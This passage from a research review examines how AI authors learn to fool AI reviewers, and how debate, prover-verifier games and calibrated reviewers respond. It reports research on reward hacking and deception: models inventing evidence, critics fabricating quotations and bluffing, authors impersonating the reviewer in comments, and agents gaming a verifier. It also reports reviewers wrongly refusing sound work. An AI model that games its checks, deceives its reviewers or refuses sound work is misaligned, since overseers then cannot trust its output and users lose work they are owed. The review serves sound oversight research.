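*Letting the reviewer choose the tests* removes the author's control over which tests are used, without requiring a full record. If a patch passes only three of ten tests and the reviewer picks three at random, the chance that the patch passes all three is 1 in 120. ProofPatch lets a reviewer design its own challenges, such as changing a number in a statement or substituting an extreme value. But the published accuracy figures cover only the tool's standard automatic checks, so we don't know whether a reviewer's own choices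 would catch more.

*Fixing the checks in advance* works just as well against selection. If the reviewer names three tests before the author runs any, three passes give the full ratio of 8. Che and colleagues tested a version of this in which the reviewer locks a formal statement and the software blocks any later change to it. In 344 runs with an AI agent, the software never accepted a file that altered a locked statement or left a proof unfinished.

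Locking a statement doesn't help if it was already wrong. In some of these runs, the researchers deliberately altered a statement before locking it. With the standard prompt, the agent proved an altered statement 11 times because it happened to be true, and the software accepted the proofs. The lock also has to cover the definitions that a statement relies on, since changing a definition changes what the statement means. When the researchers replayed real revisions of Lean's mathematics library, the tool sent 118 simulated review decisions back for another look, including 78 where the text of the theorem hadn't changed.

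An opponent could supply what the author left out if it can see the log or run the tests itself. None of the debate studies described earlier tested whether an opponent would report specific test results that the author had hidden. The closest experiments are the debates about a hidden text, where each debater could quote what the other had omitted.

In theory, a second source of evidence doesn't always help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when hiding information is burdensome, each side reveals more if the other does. When disclosing verifiable information is burdensome, each side reveals less if the other reveals more, and the person deciding can end up worse off than with a single source. A reviewer that wants an opponent to report failed tests should therefore make it easy to submit them. The reviewer also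 has to use those reports. The models in Xu's tests often had both sides of the evidence and still ruled as if there were only one.

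## Training authors and reviewers under each rule

Most of the authors described so far had never practised on the reviewer that judged them. During training, an author that is rewarded whenever its work passes gets that practice, and it will try many ways of presenting its work and keep the ones that win approval. An admission rule that works with an untrained author may therefore fail with a trained one.

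### Why the reward favours persuasion

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics problems, a program can score each attempt by comparing its final answer with an answer key. Where no key exists, another model can score the attempts, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The author model then learns to write what the reviewer model scores highly.

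Whenever the reviewer errs, training rewards or penalizes the author wrongly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of an author's patches are sound, and that the reviewer approves 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. The reviewer then approves 80% of the author's patches overall. If the author finds wording that gets 60% of its unsound patches approved, its approval rate rises to 88%. To get the same gain by writing better code, it would have to cut the share of unsound patches from 20% to about 9%. Both changes earn the same reward, but wording is usually easier to change than the quality of the code.

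*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a standard form of this training, which maximises the reward while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. In the usual solution, the trained model gives an attempt *y* at a task *x* the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, *r* is the reward and λ sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose a reviewer gives a persuasive wrong solution 0.9 and a plain right one 0.7. At λ = 10, training multiplies the odds of the persuasive solution against the plain one by about 7, and at λ = 20 by about 55. So a small but consistent mistake by the reviewer can change most of what the author writes.

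In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models on persuasion alone, using the Old Bailey trials that Cheng and colleagues had turned into games. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger model playing a juror. Its reward was essentially the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so an auditing model could count the claims the prosecutor made up.

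One juror was sceptical and started at 10%. Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised that figure by 49 percentage points on average and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 of a possible 90 points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The smaller model used invented evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the sceptical one. A reviewer that is merely harder to convince may therefore teach its author to lie more. Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones.

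Not all of this was deliberate lying. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising that their own invented claims had no support, especially when asked mid-trial. Wei and colleagues trained the models to spot such claims. The models became almost perfect at it but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. Penalising the models for each misaligned tactic the auditor found cut the number of these tactics by more than half, but the prosecutors gained far less persuasive power. The penalty also reduced coercive language more than it reduced invention and distortion.

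Having the reviewer reason before it scores doesn't remove the incentive either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares authors trained against reviewers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Authors trained against the reasoning reviewers scored very highly with a stronger model that served as the gold standard, but they did so by learning to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored highly on widely used benchmarks that rely on a model's judgment.

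### A frozen reviewer, with and without a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a team at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, is the fullest test of whether an opponent can prevent this. The author was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learning to solve competition mathematics problems. The reviewer was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team kept unchanged. The reviewer could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The author started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was reviewing a stronger one.

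The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the author for matching them.

In the version without a critic, the reviewer reads the author's solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The author's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique, and the reviewer votes after reading both. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*, so if six of the eight votes favour the author, the author gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. One model plays both author and critic, learns from both roles, and can reason privately before writing in either.

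To detect gaming, the team tracked how closely the reviewer's verdicts followed the truth, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. Let $A_r$ and $A_w$ be the numbers of right and wrongful approvals, and $R_r$ and $R_w$ the numbers of right and wrongful refusals. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{A_r R_r - A_w R_w}{\sqrt{(A_r + A_w)(R_r + R_w)(A_r + R_w)(R_r + A_w)}}$$

The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are right, and the reviewer approves 630 of those and 90 of the wrong ones. It approves 72% of all solutions, and the coefficient is 0.61. If the author then becomes more persuasive but no better at mathematics, and the reviewer approves 690 right solutions and 240 wrong ones, the approval rate rises to 93% and the coefficient falls to 0.33. The coefficient would also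 fall if a critic persuaded the reviewer to reject right solutions, so it can reveal gaming by either the author or the critic.

| Source of the author's reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 72.6% |
| Reviewer, after reading a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the true answer | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the reviewer's opinion and training on the truth. But the gain is only two points, and the 77.3% comes from a single run. The researchers also say their statistics overstate how certain the gain is, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

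The results after the peak matter more, because someone training a model on a task with no answer key can't see accuracy peak and so doesn't know when to stop. Without a critic, the author's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and the reviewer's coefficient dropped steadily. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the coefficient took much longer to drop.

Some of the difference may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained the author's solutions. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through those runs, and later versions of the author and the critic showed no consistent advantage over earlier ones, so the author was not just heading toward the same collapse more slowly.

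Without a critic, the author began to insert comments in the voice of the reviewer or of an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Over the same period, the reviewer's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial. With a critic, the author still took shortcuts but didn't start impersonating the reviewer or an opponent.

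Gaming the reviewer also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematics did. Authors rewarded according to the true answers did much better on the problems they had trained on than on unseen ones, and this gap was much smaller for authors rewarded by the reviewer. The team attributes the difference to a reviewer's weaknesses being much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few tasks on which an author can fool its reviewer could affect the author's behaviour on all the others.

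The team tried simpler remedies as well. Asking the reviewer to pick the better of two solutions led to faster gaming. Making the author write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't stop the decline. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the author helped no more than having no critic at all. (The evidence on this last point is mixed. The paper cites an experiment that picked the best of many attempts instead of training, and there, optimising the critic as well as the author added little.)

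### What the critics learned

The critics behaved worse than the authors. In early runs without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the reviewer favoured length, and the authors' accuracy collapsed. The main results come from runs that limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The researchers think that critics trained through debate with current models will game the reviewer by default, but concede that a word limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

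Even within the limits, the critics learned to object regardless of what the author had written. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because under a reward of 1 − *r* it gets no reward for persuading the reviewer that the author is right. Training therefore removed one advantage of Elasky and colleagues' untrained critic, whose objections were informative because it was free to agree.

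The researchers also weakened the reviewer by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words. The critics then relied mainly on bluffing, which easily swayed the reviewer. They made up direct quotations, falsely claimed that the author had misread the question, and wrote in bold and capital letters. The weakened reviewer's verdicts tracked the truth best with a critique and a rebuttal from the author, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the author was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal reviewer with a critique alone, although the rebuttals were also full of capitals and accusations.

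In their commentary on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team accept some of this. They keep only the author's first answer from the debate once training is over, so they can tolerate a critic that lies as long as its pressure produces better first answers. That is reasonable for training but would be a poor approach to reviewing a patch, where the reviewer's verdict decides what happens to the code.

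To test whether a critic could learn to be both persuasive and truthful, the researchers froze the author and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly accurately when trained to do so, but it improved only slowly when trained to bring the reviewer to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the reviewer's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the reviewer too rarely changed its initial judgment. If the second explanation is correct, a reviewer that doesn't respond to sound arguments also makes it harder to train models to provide them.

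The paper contrasts its findings with a concurrent experiment that had a similar design but a worse outcome. The authors' accuracy rose in that experiment too, but the critics increasingly gamed the reviewer with spurious objections, so it rejected a growing share of correct solutions. Some critics agreed with the author at first and attacked only in their last turn, when the author could no longer reply.

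The DeepMind team point to the difficulty of the task. The other experiment used easier problems, and its starting model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve and judge nearly all of them. They think this is why the experimenters limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it artificially weak. In the DeepMind experiment, the models were more capable, and both the author and the critic still had real mathematics to learn. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has varied the difficulty while holding everything else fixed. The length of the critiques may matter just as much, since DeepMind's own critics also took over until the word limit stopped them.

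Earlier and parallel attempts to train debaters have also had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in a reviewer's accuracy from such training, but its debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play the prover-estimator game, in which the critic assigns probabilities to the author's subclaims. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

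### Teaching the author to be checkable

In all of DeepMind's main runs, the reviewer stayed fixed while the author learned. Another approach trains both, so that the reviewer learns from the tricks that fooled it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. Their author model, or *prover*, is a large model that is told to be either helpful or sneaky. It gets a reward for convincing the reviewer with a right solution in the helpful role, or with a wrong one in the sneaky role. The reviewer, or *verifier*, is a much smaller model that learns from the answer key to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

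In each round of the game, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, then train a new prover against that verifier. They want to end with a verifier that accepts every right solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution from any prover. If perfect players reached an equilibrium, the verifier would do exactly that, but real models only approach this result.

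Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that passed, and the mistakes in those solutions became subtler. The effect depended on the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used to train it. Verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size resisted every attack the researchers tried after the initial round. At a thousandth, some attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round, and at a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust either, perhaps because a prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. This is a mild concern for systems such as OpenAI's code review, where the same underlying model writes and reviews the code.

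Kirchner and colleagues also gave the solutions to people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately, though the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. When the researchers instead rewarded a prover only for right answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became so strange that people struggled to judge them.

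The checkable prover was therefore less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at about 20 points in Kirchner's experiment, 60% correct instead of 80%. They propose dividing the work. One model, the *solver*, learns only to get right answers. A second, the *translator*, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and the verifier learns from both translators.

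| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner's game | 22.3% |

The translator thus removed almost all of the loss in score, but the comparison probably overstates its benefit. Kim and Lee's single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, and they say this may be another main cause of its poor score. The models were also small and old (Llama 2 and Qwen2), and no people judged whether the translations were easier to check.

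The translator is rewarded for being more convincing than average when the solver's answer is right, and penalised for it when the answer is wrong. Unlike the author in the original patch example, an author trained this way should find it hard to defend its bad work, so its defences would help a reviewer judge that work. But this reward needs an answer key during training, and nobody has shown that this behaviour carries over to work without one.

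### Teaching the reviewer when to move

A reviewer can also be trained without an author that learns to fool it. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give honest confidence ratings. The model reads a problem and two attempted solutions, explains its assessment, and rates each solution from 0 to 10. Training converts a rating *v* into a probability $\hat p = 0.1 + 0.08v$ that the solution is right. The reward is $\log \hat p$ if the solution is right and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it is wrong.

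Under this reward, a reviewer that gives a rating of 10 loses 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.3 if it is wrong, while a rating of 5 loses it 0.69 either way. A reviewer that is 80% sure the solution is right does best on average with a rating of 8.75, which converts to 80%. One that is more than 90% sure does best with a 10. The reward therefore encourages calibration, but a user who read a rating of 8.75 as 87.5% would be slightly overconfident.

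The model started out giving high ratings to nearly everything. With training it learned to separate right solutions from wrong ones, including when both attempts at a problem were wrong. Majority voting can't detect those cases if both attempts make the same mistake. The training needed a right-or-wrong label for every solution, and Garg and colleagues discarded problems that a program couldn't mark reliably. They didn't train any author to persuade the reviewer, so the reviewer might not stay calibrated against an author that had learned to exploit it.

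In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions and recorded several possible replies at each turn, creating a branching tree of conversations. A reply scored well if it led to right answers later in the conversation. The better reply sometimes resisted a wrong suggestion and sometimes accepted a correction. The researchers then trained models to prefer the better replies, using only examples of resisting, only examples of accepting, or an equal mix.

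| Training of Llama-3.1-70B | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% | 40% |
| Accepting only | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| Resisting only | 15% | 44% | 43% |
| Both | 23% | 73% | 73% |

Training only to resist gave the best result in the first column, but it also made the model refuse good corrections and, in some runs, badly damaged its ability to answer at all. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad suggestions, the balanced training raised accuracy from 49% to 64% on average across three models.

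The balanced models switched to the suggested answer when they found it likely and their own unlikely. This works for trivia, where a model often half-remembers the truth. It protects a reviewer much less against an unsound patch whose description sounds right, because the plausible answer is then wrong.

Some later work has trained models only for resistance. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) takes a question, adds a remark that the user prefers a wrong answer, and trains the model to respond as it did to the plain question. The model supplies its own training targets, so they stay up to date as models improve. But the right response never depends on the added remark, so these examples can't teach a model when to accept a correction.

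*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) is closer to a successor, because it treats sycophancy and stubbornness as a pair of errors. It tests a model on the same question in four conditions: plain, with a user pressing for an answer, with a document that supports a different answer, and with both. The model should change its answer in response to the document but not the pressure. The method steers the model's attention towards evidence and away from pressure, without retraining the model. Its definition of evidence is the weak point for a reviewer, because the test documents are deliberately false and a model that sticks to the truth counts as stubborn. A reviewer should follow documents in this way only if it knows that the author didn't write them.

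### Tying the explanation to a checked fact

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) tests whether training can make a model's explanations trustworthy by tying them to facts that a program has checked. In one experiment, a model reads a piece of code, writes an explanation in prose, and then states specific claims in fixed tags, such as how the running time grows with the input. A program supplies the correct values for these claims. During training, a simple classifier tries to predict those values from the model's internal state while the model processes the explanation, and the training adjusts the model until the classifier succeeds.

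The classifier succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% without this training, but the model's explanations were still wrong. For example, the model tagged the running time of a sorting routine correctly but wrote that the code sums a list in a single pass. In a controlled rerun, explanations named the right running time in only about 18% of cases, while random guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

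The extra training signal acts on the model's internal state and does not affect its choice of words. Making the signal up to 10,000 times stronger did not change the text. The researchers had trained the model on explanations deliberately paired with the wrong code, so bad explanations were expected. The result is still useful because even a strong link between the internal state and the facts did not improve them.

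Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest rewarding the claims the model writes when the program confirms them, but they haven't tried this. Until someone does, a reviewer of such a model should check its tagged claims and give no credit to the prose around them.

### What each admission rule would need

The four rules call for different kinds of training, and researchers have tried some far more than others.

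| Admission rule | What training would reward | Labels needed | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the justification | Author: approval from a reviewer that sees only the work | None, if the reviewer's verdict is the reward | In none of these studies |
| Read it as an unproven claim | Author: the reviewer's approval. Reviewer: calibrated ratings, or good responses to persuasion | None for the author; right answers for the reviewer | Yes, separately, and together in prover-verifier games |
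| Admit only checkable evidence | Author: claims that pass a check | The result of each check | Only in part |
| Admit argument and an opponent | Author: votes in its favour. Critic: votes against the author | None | Yes, mainly in mathematics |

Withholding the justifications would remove some of the tricks that DeepMind's authors learned. For example, an author can't impersonate the reviewer in text that the reviewer never reads. But in mathematics, the solution is both the work and the argument for it. A reviewer that saw only the final answer would have to solve the problem itself, and DeepMind's reviewer managed that about two thirds of the time. Code and shell commands are easier to separate from their justifications, but training would probably teach authors to persuade through whatever the reviewer still sees, such as code comments or file names. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published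 a test of its command reviewer against an author trained to get past it.

Of the experiments with authors, Wei and colleagues' comes closest to the rule that admits only checkable evidence, because it penalized claims outside a fixed list of evidence. But a model applied the penalty, along with penalties for other tactics, and the juror still read everything the prosecutor wrote. Nobody in these studies has trained an author against a reviewer like the Tribunal, where unsupported statements can't count. Such an author would gain little by inventing quotations, but it would still benefit from running more tests and reporting only the passes.

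The same rule might also have helped in the DeepMind debates. A program could have compared each quotation in a critique with the problem and the author's solution, and deleted those that didn't match. This would probably have stopped the invented quotations, though no one has tested this. The critics might have switched to bluffs that a text search can't catch, such as claiming that the author had misread the question. Rerunning the weakened-reviewer experiment with this filter would show whether the reviewer's verdicts became more accurate or the critics only changed their tactics.

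## Testing a reviewer against misleading explanations

To find out whether a reviewer responds to the work or to the author's explanation of it, a tester has to hold the work fixed and change only the explanation. The tester can't tell from the reviewer's accuracy on ordinary submissions, because both the work and the explanation change from one submission to the next.

### One patch, two explanations

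Suppose a team collects patches that it already knows to be sound or unsound, and writes a weak and a strong explanation for each. The reviewer judges every patch twice, in separate conversations, with the same code and the same instructions. If the verdict changes, only the explanation or chance can be responsible. The approval rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Weak explanation | Strong explanation |
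|---|---|---|
| Unsound patches approved | 15% | 40% |
| Sound patches approved | 80% | 95% |

The strong explanations raise the reviewer's approval of unsound patches by 25 points. This increase is the reviewer's *persuasion effect*, and all of it is error because the code hasn't changed. With weak explanations, the reviewer approves sound patches 65 points more often than unsound ones, which is its *evidence effect*.

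A tester needs to measure both the persuasion effect and the evidence effect. A reviewer that refuses everything or approves everything has a persuasion effect of zero, so it would look perfect on that measure alone. Its evidence effect is also zero, which shows that evidence doesn't change its decisions.

The 15-point rise for sound patches is harder to interpret. The reviewer may have been swayed there too, or the explanations may have led it to something in the code that it had missed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, helps here. It separates how well a judge can tell two kinds of case apart, *d′*, from how high the judge sets the bar for accepting one, *c*. Let $R_u$ and $R_s$ be the shares of unsound and sound patches that the reviewer refuses, and let *z* convert a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

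$$d' = z(R_u) - z(R_s), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(R_u) + z(R_s)\,]$$

With weak explanations, *d′* is 1.88 and *c* is 0.10. With strong ones, *d′* is 1.90 and *c* is −0.70. The reviewer still tells good patches from bad ones as well as before, but it has lowered its threshold for approval. If it had still approved 80% of sound patches when given strong explanations, *d′* would have dropped to 1.10, and the reviewer would have become worse at telling them apart. Stricter instructions might correct a low threshold, but they wouldn't restore a lost ability to tell good patches from bad ones.

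Lowering the reviewer's bar for approval still makes each approval weaker evidence that a patch is good. An approval has a likelihood ratio of 80/15, or 5.3, when explanations are weak, but only 95/40, or 2.4, when they are strong. A team that starts out 80% confident in a patch should be about 96% confident after an approval with a weak explanation and about 90% confident after one with a strong explanation.

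How many patches does such a test need? When the same cases go through both conditions, the smallest difference that a test will detect four times in five is roughly

$$2.8\,\sqrt{s/n}$$

where *n* is the number of cases and *s* is the share whose verdict changes in either direction. This agrees with what Pavlíček and colleagues report for their 300 claims. Comparisons that changed 19% to 25% of the outcomes could resolve seven or eight points, those that changed 6% to 13% could resolve four to six, and none could resolve three. A persuasion effect of 25 points would show up with about 40 unsound patches. An effect of five points that changes one verdict in ten would take about 310.

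### Explanations can lower the bar or raise it

*Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) reported that changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions substantially increased wrongful approvals by reviewers, and that warning the reviewers reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Ordinary explanations can have a similar effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions about medical images, charts and photographs, each with a proposed answer. The 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones each appeared with and without an explanation.

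| Average of 14 reviewers | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 58% | 70% |
| Right answers approved | 77% | 87% |

Without explanations, the reviewers approved right answers only 19 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Adding an explanation raised approval of wrong answers by 13 points, so for these reviewers the explanation mattered about two thirds as much as whether the answer was right. On average, *c* fell and *d′* didn't clearly change, as in the invented example.

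Overall accuracy reflected little of this, falling by less than two points, because the reviewers also approved more right answers. One model, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall while catching fewer wrong answers.

Cai and colleagues deliberately made some explanations persuasive, but these worked no better than plain ones. Two controls suggest that an explanation's content matters, not just its presence. Text that sounded thorough but gave no specifics made the reviewers very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made all 14 much stricter.

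The explanations also helped at least one reviewer, which the average doesn't show. With them, GPT-5.6 Luna refused 39% of the wrong answers instead of 28%, and 17% of the right ones instead of 23%, though it showed the usual weakness on a second dataset. The questions were also hard, and the models answered only about half of them correctly on their own with reasoning at the lowest setting. On a set of easy questions, which the reviewers answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive explanations lowered the refusal rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

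Telling the reviewers to be conservative helped on average but not reliably. It raised one model's refusal of wrong answers by 23 points and lowered another's by one.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from a month earlier, found nearly the reverse. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation either met all of them or broke exactly one, and the reviewing model could always see the customer review that revealed the violation. The researchers varied how much the recommendation's author wrote about its own checking, from nothing to a long list of steps it claimed to have taken.

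The reviewers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations however long the author's account was, and 98% of the time they named the requirement the recommendation broke. But longer accounts made some of them refuse more good recommendations. Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly refused 58% of the good ones when the author wrote nothing and 96% when it wrote the longest account. The rate rose much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

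Qwen3-Next would have earned a top score on a test that used only unsound work, because its persuasion effect was about zero. But its evidence effect fell from about 40 points to almost nothing. Its confidence didn't help identify the errors either, averaging 94 out of 100 when it wrongly refused a recommendation and 95 when it rightly accepted one.

Part of this effect came from a flaw in how the evidence was presented to the reviewers. In half the trials, the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant, and about 60% of the wrongful refusals in those trials cited the missing name. Adding it cut Qwen3-Next's wrongful refusal rate with the author's longest account from 96% to 65%. But even with every review labelled, the rate rose from 25% to 65% as the author's account grew longer. The reviewer often seemed to treat any requirement that wasn't positively proven as unmet.

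Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations and no restaurant names, the detailed accounts are worth using only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

Explanations made one set of reviewers more lenient and the other more severe, possibly because the two sets differed in how easily they could check the claims. Chen and colleagues' reviewers had the decisive fact in plain text, and their instructions warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong. Cai and colleagues' reviewers had to find it in an image that many of them read badly. A reviewer that can't check a claim may rely on how reasonable it sounds, while one that can may treat every extra claim as something else to verify. Neither study tested this, and 19 restaurant tasks are limited evidence.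 Chen and colleagues also say that their result doesn't cover hidden errors, where a misleading explanation would be most useful.

### A reviewer that ignores the explanation

In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (October 2026), Zhang and Wu applied the fixed-work design to a pipeline in which one model answers a question and passes its reasoning (the rationale) to a second model, which judges whether the evidence supports the answer. For each of 400 questions, they kept the evidence and proposed answer the same and varied the rationale, which was either missing, original, harmlessly reworded or corrupted with a factual error.

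The table shows how often the reviewer's judgment of support differed from its judgment with the original rationale.

| Reviewer | Harmless rewording | Corrupted rationale |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, told to check the rationale | 1–4% | 34–55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, told only to judge support for the answer | 0–2.5% | 10–22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 0% | 2–8% |

When the researchers ran the first reviewer twice on identical inputs, 1.5% of its judgments changed, so the harmless rewordings had almost no effect beyond chance, but the corruptions clearly had an effect.

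If an answer is right but its rationale contains a false statement, a reviewer could reasonably reject the two together or accept the answer, depending on what its verdict is for, so a changed judgment isn't always a mistake. People examined 42 of the corrupted cases. In 13, the reviewer had rejected a correct answer because of its bad rationale, and in 16 it had accepted the output despite the corruption. The other 13 showed neither failure.

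Asking the reviewer about the answer and the rationale separately clears up much of the confusion between them. Zhang and Wu did this on 100 of the questions, asking whether the evidence supported the answer and whether the rationale was faithful to it. With corrupted rationales, the reviewer still found the answer supported 84% to 90% of the time but called the rationale faithful only 11% to 12% of the time. A code reviewer could also judge the code and its explanation separately, with only the verdict on the code determining whether the patch is merged.

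Corrupted rationales had little effect on DeepSeek-R1, probably because it worked out the answer from the evidence. That protects it from a misleading author, but it also makes the rationale of little use. Zhang and Wu call such a channel *inert* and point out that it adds complexity to a system without any benefit.

It's less clear that R1 lost anything, because the first reviewer was about as accurate without rationales as with accurate ones. A short packet already contained all the evidence, so a rationale had little to add. The author of a patch, by contrast, can point to one function in a large code base, and this experiment doesn't show whether R1 would use that information. A tester could find out by including some true explanations that name a decisive fact the reviewer is unlikely to find alone. A reviewer that resists corrupted explanations and improves with these true ones would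 be much more useful than one that ignores both.

### Testing a reason by removing it

A reviewer can test some explanations by experiment. If a patch's author writes that a length check keeps the code safe, the reviewer can delete the check and see whether a test fails. If none does, either the check wasn't needed or the tests don't cover the case it guards against.

Lee, Kim and Park (October 2026) stress-tested an automated version of this idea in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* Their agent designs systems that learn to make predictions from data, such as whether a bank customer is a bad credit risk. It chooses the data columns, the type of model and the model's settings, and gives reasons for its choices. A program then negates each reason in turn. For example, if the agent claims that income matters, the program removes the income column, retrains the system and measures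 how much its accuracy falls.

The *Rationale Consistency Score* is the average fall. If *E* is the set of claims, *Q(P)* is the accuracy of design *P*, and $P^{\neg C}$ is the design with claim *C* negated, then

$$\text{RCS}(P) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{C \in E} \max\bigl(0,\; Q(P) - Q(P^{\neg C})\bigr)$$

Suppose a design is 80% accurate and the agent gives four reasons for it. Negating the first lowers accuracy by six points, negating the second lowers it by two, and negating the others doesn't lower it. The score is 8/4, or two points. It measures whether the stated reasons matter to the design, so a poor design can still have a high score.

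The formula also has an obvious weakness. If the agent drops its two useless reasons, the score doubles to four points and the design hasn't changed. (The version that Lee and colleagues ran tests some claims together, so dropping one doesn't always raise the score.)

The agent makes a series of attempts, and the reward for each is its accuracy plus the score times a weight λ. This gives the agent some incentive to write reasons that score well, whether or not they are informative. Lee and colleagues describe four ways the score could then fail, and test for each.

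| Failure | How to detect it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score gives no signal | Count how often it falls back on a default value | 0% to 9.3%, depending on the task |
| The score puts no real pressure on the agent | Calculate the pressure ratio | At most 0.089 in the usual set-up |
| The agent states fewer claims | Increase the weight and count the claims | No consistent fall |
| The agent queries the verifier first and keeps the claims that pass | Allow queries and compare the results on unseen data | Signs of it on four tasks out of six |

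The *pressure ratio* compares the score's contribution to the reward with how much accuracy varies between attempts:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{average of } \lambda \times \text{RCS over all attempts}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy across attempts}}$$

If λ is 0.1 and the score is typically 0.02, the score adds 0.002 to the reward. If accuracy varies by about 0.04 between attempts, the ratio of these two amounts, ρ, is 0.05, and the agent gains far more by improving its design than by polishing its reasons. In the usual set-up, ρ was between 0.007 and 0.089. When the score has so little effect on the reward, an agent's failure to game it doesn't show whether it can be gamed.

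The low pressure came partly from a rule that reduced the score's weight when accuracy was low. On the credit task, the verifier's weight was set to 0.088 in the configuration but averaged 0.030 in practice, so the configuration overstated its influence almost three times.

The ratio is high on a task where accuracy hardly varies, even if the score changes no decisions, so Lee and colleagues also counted how often the score changed which design won. In the usual set-up, this happened in 5 of 18 runs, and only between equally accurate designs.

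They then raised the weight until ρ reached 42 on one task and 64 on another. The score now changed the winner in roughly three quarters of the runs, sometimes lowering accuracy by about 20 points. The number of claims still didn't fall consistently, even with a different search method and about twice as many attempts.

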